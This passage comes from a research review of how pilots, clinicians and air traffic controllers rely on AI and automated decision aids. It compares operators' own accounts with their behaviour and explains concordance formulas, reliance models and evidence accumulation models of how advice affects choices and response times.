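Professional pilots' accounts also matched their behaviour. According to Mosier, those who reported feeling accountable for their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. In the trauma study, clinicians said that recommendations often came after their first answer, which matched the timestamps.

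These cases show that people can know their general habits. But a student may know that she relies heavily on an aid without knowing which of her decisions it changed. Even the correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in errors unexplained.

People's accounts probably also depend on what they are willing to admit. Skitka's students risked little by conceding that they had let the aid do the work, whereas a pilot who says the same about an engine shutdown admits to a breach of good practice. A doctor may likewise prefer to say that the AI only agreed with her. People who make such denials are withholding something they know, but to a coder they sound the same as people who are honestly unaware of the aid's influence. Researchers can reduce the pressure to deny it by making the purpose of a question less obvious, as Manzey and colleagues did by hiding their question about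 trust in the aid among 17 others.

### How far this supports subconscious use

The studies differ in how closely they resemble an expert's decision in an emergency, and their mismatches have different likely causes.

| Study | Participants | Time pressure | Most likely cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, false fire | Professional pilots | An apparent emergency | Forgotten and reconstructed, or misread at the time |
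| Manzey and colleagues, nitrogen readings | Trained students | A visible timer but no deadline | No access to the contradictory reading |
| Skitka, reliability estimates | Students | Ten seconds for gauge events | None of the three: a low opinion of the aid is compatible with relying on it |
| Westin, rejected own solutions | Experienced controllers | Live simulated traffic | None of the three: details of their solutions varied |
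| Glickman and Sharot, underestimated influence | Non-experts | Not an emergency | No access, or unwillingness to admit it |
| Jin and colleagues, private notes | Chatbot users | Ten minutes per task | Not said |

Time pressure could well widen the gap between accounts and behaviour, though none of the studies in the table compared people's accounts with and without time pressure. Mosier summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, especially when indicators conflicted. A pilot who has skipped a check has more to fill in when describing the decision afterwards, but Mosier's summary covers only what the pilots did.

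This evidence is only indirectly relevant to Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that pilots used the AI in "more subconscious" ways. The best-documented mistakes are about what people saw when they checked, whereas a usage strategy depends on other facts, such as whether the person already had a choice in mind and whether the recommendation made her more confident in it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew they had received a fire message. They could have correctly described their strategy as acting on the alert after a check, and been wrong only about what they saw when they checked.

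The evidence also does not show that subconscious use is common. The researchers arranged for the automation to fail because failures make reliance visible, but failures are weak evidence about the many occasions when advice is right and an operator glances at it and carries on. Even when the aid failed, 73 of the 88 students in Manzey's second experiment both rejected the wrong diagnosis and recalled everything they had checked. They had to click for every reading, which may have made recall easier than it would be after a glance at a list.

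## Inferring strategies from choices and response times

Researchers can study how advice influences people without asking them about it. They compare people's choices with and without the advice, or time those choices, and infer what process could have produced the pattern. This avoids the gaps in people's own accounts. But several strategies can produce the same pattern, so the conclusion depends on what the researcher assumes about how people combine advice with their own judgement.

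### A first estimate from concordance

Suppose people hand a share $a$ of their decisions to the AI and make the rest exactly as they would without it. If $q$ is their concordance without advice, their concordance with advice is

$$C = a + (1-a)\,q \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{C-q}{1-q}$$

In the 2023 sepsis study, clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's in about 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it. This gives

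$$a = \frac{0.42-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.13$$

On this account, clinicians handed over about nine of their 72 decisions with AI.

That estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the 33% comes from only 24 decisions. A rough 95% confidence interval for $a$, which treats the decisions as independent, runs from −0.23 to 0.38. A share of decisions can't be negative, but a negative value of $a$ would mean that the advice led people to reject the recommended option more often than it led them to choose it.

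More data would narrow the interval but would not solve the other problems. One is that opposite influences cancel out. Suppose clinicians make 100 decisions and would match the AI in 33 of them without seeing its advice. The advice persuades them to follow the AI in 24 other cases, but in 15 of the 33 it makes them suspicious and they choose something else. They then match the AI 42 times, so $a$ is still 0.13, although the advice changed 39 decisions. The formula also misses any decision in which a clinician moved towards the AI's plan without fully adopting it.

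Confirmation doesn't show up at all. Ines would have chosen the same airport anyway, so her decision counts towards $q$ no matter how much the recommendation reassured her.

The formula also fits more than one explanation of the decisions it does detect. People might hand a share $a$ of decisions to the AI before thinking about them, or they might always reach their own answer first and then switch in a share $a$ of the cases where the AI disagrees. Concordance is $q + (1-q)a$ in both cases. Even a perfect measurement of $a$ would therefore not show whether people adopted the recommendation at the start or switched to it later.

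Finally, a single overall share doesn't show whether people followed the right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore uses two rates, a *hit rate* for following correct advice and a *false alarm rate* for following incorrect advice. Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each would get 80 right alone, as would the AI, and each person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Each person would disagree with the AI 32 times, and the AI would be right in 16 of those cases. Both people switch to the AI's answer 16 times, so both have an $a$ of 0.5. The first switches in 12 of the cases where the AI is right and four where it is wrong, and gets 88 right overall. The second switches in eight of each and stays at 80.

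### Estimating reliance without asking for an answer first

A researcher can measure switching by asking for an answer, showing the advice and asking again. But committing to an answer first may change how people use the advice, and many real systems show their advice straight away. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to estimate reliance when the advice is on the screen from the start. They estimate what a person would have answered alone from that person's performance on other problems and other people's performance on the same problem.

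The model needs people's choices and confidence ratings on some problems without AI, and their choices on others with it. It also needs the correct answers, the AI's recommendations and the AI's confidence in them. The first step is to estimate the probability $\theta$ that a person would answer a problem correctly without help:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s\,A - d$$

Here $A$ is the person's ability, $d$ is the problem's difficulty, and $s$ is how sharply the problem separates able people from less able ones. For example, with $A = 1.4$, $d = 1$ and $s = 1$, $\theta$ is about 0.60.

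Tejeda and colleagues assume that a person who gets the answer wrong picks at random from the other options. They also assume that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability $\alpha$. With $L$ possible answers, the chance that the final answer matches the AI's is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AI right:}\quad & \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha \\
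\text{AI wrong:}\quad & w + (1-w)\,\alpha, \qquad w = \frac{1-\theta}{L-1}
\end{aligned}$$

Both lines are the earlier mixture formula, with $\theta$ or $w$ in place of $q$. If $\theta$ is 0.60, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are 16 possible answers, the person matches the AI's answer 80% of the time when it is correct and 51% of the time when it is incorrect.

This model improves on the simple mixture by letting $\alpha$ vary. The researchers estimated a separate value for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the version of the AI (three versions). They used the problems each person did alone to infer how confident that person would have been before seeing the advice. They estimated individual and group values together, so that the group average makes the estimates for people with little data more stable.

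The researchers tested the model on 60 people recruited online, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. Each person classified 192 pictures with AI advice and 64 without, and saw the correct answer after each one. The AI had three versions: one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Another 75 people did a similar task but answered alone before seeing the advice, so the researchers could count how often they changed their answers.

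The switching inferred by the model in the first group resembled the switching the researchers counted in the second. In both groups, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate version of the AI. This is good evidence that the method can find the broad pattern of reliance.

This result is weaker evidence that the method can measure one person's reliance, because the two groups were different people and the researchers compared averages. The model also somewhat underpredicted how much the AI improved accuracy. Because people seldom reported medium confidence, the researchers required $\alpha$ to change in only one direction as a person's confidence rose, and this constraint produced part of the orderly relationship between $\alpha$ and confidence. The direct counts showed the same ordering without the constraint, which is reassuring.

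The bigger limitation for identifying strategies is the model's assumption that everyone reaches their own answer first. If someone instead reads the AI's answer first and looks for problems with it, the equations treat her as if she had formed her own answer and then switched. They also treat agreement with the AI as having no effect, so they cannot detect confirmation. The model does not use the confidence ratings participants gave when they had AI, though a researcher could use them to check whether agreement raised confidence.

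### Different types of user

Groups that behave very differently can have the same average $\alpha$. If it is 0.5, everyone may switch about half the time, or half the people may always switch while the others never do. A researcher could distinguish these cases with ten disagreements per person, because the number of switches would cluster around five in the first case and at zero and ten in the second. With only one disagreement per person, the two cases would look identical. Each pilot in Zhang's study met each emergency only once, so this method could not have sorted the pilots into types.

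In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) model users as a mixture of several types, each relying on AI in its own way. Their model consistently predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives they compared it with. This supports the idea that people rely on AI in qualitatively different ways. However, a type in such a model is a pattern of choices, and may not match a strategy that anyone would recognise as their own.

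*Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior* (Marques Mourato and Boidot, 2026) refined Tejeda's model and applied it to sonar analysts, who are closer to the operators this report covers. The analysts classified sonar images as mines or harmless objects, with advice from two people and an AI. Fairly simple models could predict their behaviour. The paper also used the models to examine whether differences between analysts mattered more than differences between images, which affects whether it makes sense to describe an analyst as a "truster" or an "ignorer".

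Another approach is to compare people with an ideal user of the same advice. The average reliance pattern of Tejeda's participants was more accurate than 87% to 97% of randomly generated patterns, depending on the version of the AI. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), by contrast, 127 people using a diagnostic aid consistently did worse than the best possible strategy. These results are compatible, since a person can beat most random strategies and still fall short of the best one. But neither comparison shows how people arrived at their choices, because someone can use advice inefficiently by trusting it too little or by trusting it on the wrong occasions.

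### How evidence accumulation models work

Response times can reveal influences that leave the choice unchanged. To interpret them, psychologists often use *evidence accumulation models*, in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one answer has enough. The *linear ballistic accumulator* is a simple version that treats a decision as a race. Each answer has its own running total of evidence, which begins at a starting level $k$ and grows at a steady rate $v$. The first total to reach its threshold $b$ determines the choice. The time that answer $i$ would take is

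$$T_i = t_0 + \frac{b_i - k_i}{v_i}$$

where $t_0$ covers the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

The starting levels and rates vary randomly from one decision to the next, so the wrong answer sometimes wins. Each part of the model affects choices and response times differently. A higher threshold makes people slower and more accurate, which psychologists interpret as caution. A shorter distance to the threshold for one answer makes people choose that answer faster and more often. Clearer evidence increases the rate for the correct answer. Researchers find the parameter values that best reproduce how often people gave each answer and the whole spread of their response times.

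Advice can change the rates at which evidence accumulates in two ways. *Excitation* speeds up accumulation for the recommended answer, and *inhibition* slows it for the other answer. As an invented example, suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other, which is called a conflict, and the correct answer is "conflict". Each answer needs 80 more units of evidence. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" grows by 40 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 25. Advice changes a rate by 10 units a second.

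| Advice | Effect | "Conflict" would take | "No conflict" would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Correct | Excitation | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Correct | Inhibition | 2.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Incorrect | Excitation | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Incorrect | Inhibition | 2.7 s | 3.2 s |

The controller answers correctly in every row, so her choices show no influence of the advice. But correct advice speeds her up only through excitation, and incorrect advice slows her correct answer only through inhibition. Incorrect advice also narrows the gap between the two answers, so random variation will produce more mistakes.

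The difference matters for overreliance because strong enough excitation could trigger an answer with hardly any evidence from the aircraft themselves. With inhibition, the controller still needs evidence for the advised answer, because inhibition only holds back the answer that the advice opposes.

### Air traffic conflicts with an imperfect aid

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects in 24 people, mostly students. Each person judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft over two days, with eight seconds per pair. For half the pairs, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers told participants that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more of their bonus than rejecting correct advice, which discouraged blind reliance.

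| Aid's advice | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Time for correct answers with aid | Time for correct answers without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Incorrect | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The figures without the aid come from matching pairs of aircraft, so they can be used to test whether people hand over a fixed share of decisions. When the advice was correct, concordance rose from 89% to 94%, which gives an $a$ of about 0.45. When the advice was incorrect, following it meant making an error, so concordance rose from 11% to 27%, which gives an $a$ of only about 0.18. If participants had blindly handed over 45% of their decisions, their accuracy with incorrect advice would have fallen to about 49%, but it was 73%. They evidently resisted the advice more when it was wrong, presumably because the aircraft gave them good evidence against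 it.

The response times suggest inhibition, because correct advice did not speed people up, while incorrect advice slowed their correct answers by almost half a second. The model fitted by Strickland and colleagues supports this reading, with a large inhibition effect and a much smaller excitation effect. In simulations from the model, inhibition accounted for most of the aid's benefits and harms.

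They also tested a reviewer's suggestion that people might take in the advice before looking at the aircraft, which would give the recommended answer a head start. The data did not support adding this to the model. This is evidence against one simple form of anchoring, at least in a task where people had to answer quickly and had good reason to distrust the aid. It is weaker evidence about how a pilot would use advice when spending a minute checking the first airport on a list.

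A follow-up by the same group, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Participants used the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser and still relied on the aircraft for the evidence that triggered their answer. The more reliable aid influenced their decisions directly, through excitation. This direct influence was stronger in people who trusted the aid more, so the estimate from their behaviour partly agreed with what they said about the aid.

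Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise the research so far in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. People generally rely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. If that holds outside the laboratory, operators may use a better AI differently, and findings from mediocre aids may not apply to it.

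The guide also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged conflicts, in some conditions while also watching for aircraft with particular call signs. Excitation was lower with this extra task. Strickland and colleagues consider this a sensible adaptation, because a quick answer about the conflict could make people miss the call sign. The evidence for the difference was fairly strong, but there was no good evidence that excitation differed from zero either with or without the extra task. Strickland and colleagues also write that the aid caused inhibition in all conditions, although one of their two statistical tests gave almost no evidence either way when there was no extra task. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that an aid may trigger people's answers less when they are busy.

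### Caution about advice labelled as AI

Response times can reveal differences that don't appear in people's choices. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people recruited online to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other participants, and was right about two-thirds of the time. People agreed with the two sources about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI.

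The delay could mean that people were more cautious about the AI, less inclined to agree with it from the outset, or slower to gather evidence when it was advising them. The researchers fitted versions of the accumulator model that allowed for these possibilities and found higher thresholds for the AI, which suggests that people were more cautious. In a second experiment with another 46 people, the human advice supposedly came from radiologists. People were again slower with the AI, this time by 47 milliseconds.

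The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence that greater caution explains it. In the first experiment, the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for the AI ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on whether the advice was correct and whether the person agreed with it. In the second experiment, it ranged from 31% to 83%, which is weak support for a difference in caution.

The model also showed a much larger preference for agreeing, whoever the adviser was. This preference may also correspond to using advice as a starting point, but in the air traffic study, a head start for the recommended answer did not help to explain the data. The tasks may explain the difference, because people looking at X-rays had to press "agree" or "disagree" and so judged the advice, whereas people watching aircraft judged the aircraft. Asking operators to accept or reject a recommendation might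 itself encourage them to reason backward from it, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show this.

### What each strategy should leave behind

Choices and response times are most informative when combined with a record of what people looked at and said. The table lists the traces that each strategy should leave, as predicted from its definition and the findings above. None of these experiments tested all of the predictions.

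| Strategy | Choice | Timing | Information search | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Moves towards the advice, good or bad, unless a check finds a fault | Fast if the option passes the check | Recommendation first, then facts about that option | Names the recommended option first, then checks it |
| Confirmation | Same as without advice | Slower if the advice disagrees, perhaps faster if it agrees | Facts or own option first, then the recommendation, then little else | States own choice, then reassurance |
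| Fallback | Matches the advice mainly when own options are poor | Slow, with a late turn to the recommendation | Several own options, then the recommended one | Rejects own options, then accepts the advice |
| Negotiation | Partly matches the advice, or follows it after changes to the criteria | Slow | Goes back and forth between the advice and the facts, or edits the criteria | Accepts some parts and objects to others |
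| Ignoring | Same as without advice | Same whether the advice agrees or disagrees | Little or no attention to the recommendation | No mention, or a dismissal |

Some pairs of strategies look the same in one or more of these records.

| Pair | Cannot be told apart by | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation and ignoring | Choice, or speech if the person says nothing about the advice | A rise in confidence when the advice agrees, or a delay when it disagrees |
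| Starting point and confirmation | Choice when the advice is good; also search and speech if the person had an unspoken plan | A choice recorded before the advice appears, or repeated cases with bad advice |
| Starting point and fallback | Final choice, and the estimates $a$ and $\alpha$ | The order in which the person examined the options |
| Negotiation and a fresh reassessment | A choice close to the advice | Edits to the criteria, or remarks about which parts the person kept |

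It is particularly hard to tell from a single decision whether an operator used advice to confirm her own judgment or ignored it. If a pilot glances at advice that agrees with her and says nothing, researchers would need to know how confident or how fast she would have been without it. They can estimate this from hundreds of similar decisions, but not from a single emergency, such as a heart attack on a flight over the Atlantic.

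Even a delay can have more than one explanation. Strickland and colleagues suggest that researchers with too few observations to fit the model could look for its pattern in simpler measures: correct advice improves accuracy, while incorrect advice reduces it and slows people down. This would be practical in a realistic simulator. But a doctor who notices that the AI disagrees and rechecks the scan would produce the same pattern. Her delay would come from that deliberate recheck, which she could probably describe, rather than from the slower build-up of evidence in the model.

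A timestamped first answer, like those in the trauma study, is simpler evidence because it can be interpreted without a model. This method works only if the advice arrives late enough for people to answer first, and it does not show whether they then read the advice.

### From two-second choices to emergencies

The 2021 air traffic experiment produced 57,600 decisions from 24 people, while Zhang's pilots made 96 in total. No statistical method can make up for that gap, because researchers can't have airline pilots divert hundreds of times without turning a rare emergency into a routine task. Repetition also changes the behavior they are studying. In Strickland's experiment, the effect of inhibition was smaller on the second day, so people were still adjusting to the aid after hundreds of decisions.

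The tasks are also much simpler than the decisions in this field. A participant who watches two aircraft for two seconds may well gather evidence at a roughly steady rate, but a pilot choosing an airport reads a table, talks to the crew, remembers something about traffic and starts again with another option. A model that treats that whole process as a single race between answers could be fitted, but its parameter estimates might not mean much. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) stresses that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions.

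*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews applications of these models to more realistic work, including air traffic control, driving, medical images and maritime surveillance. Most participants in the advice experiments described here were students or people recruited online, with the sonar analysts as the main exception. Experts might give advice less weight because their own evidence is stronger, or they might recognise the situation so quickly that they decide before the advice has any effect, and data from novices cannot show which of these happens.

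Even a well-fitted parameter is not a strategy in the sense that people who code speech use the word. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people may have used inhibition because it let them benefit from the aid without depending on it, which makes it sound like a choice. They also compare it to the Stroop effect, in which people are involuntarily slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The model fits both accounts equally well because it doesn't represent what a person intends or notices. An estimate of strong inhibition could describe a controller who deliberately discounts signs that contradict the aid, or one who doesn't know she is doing so.
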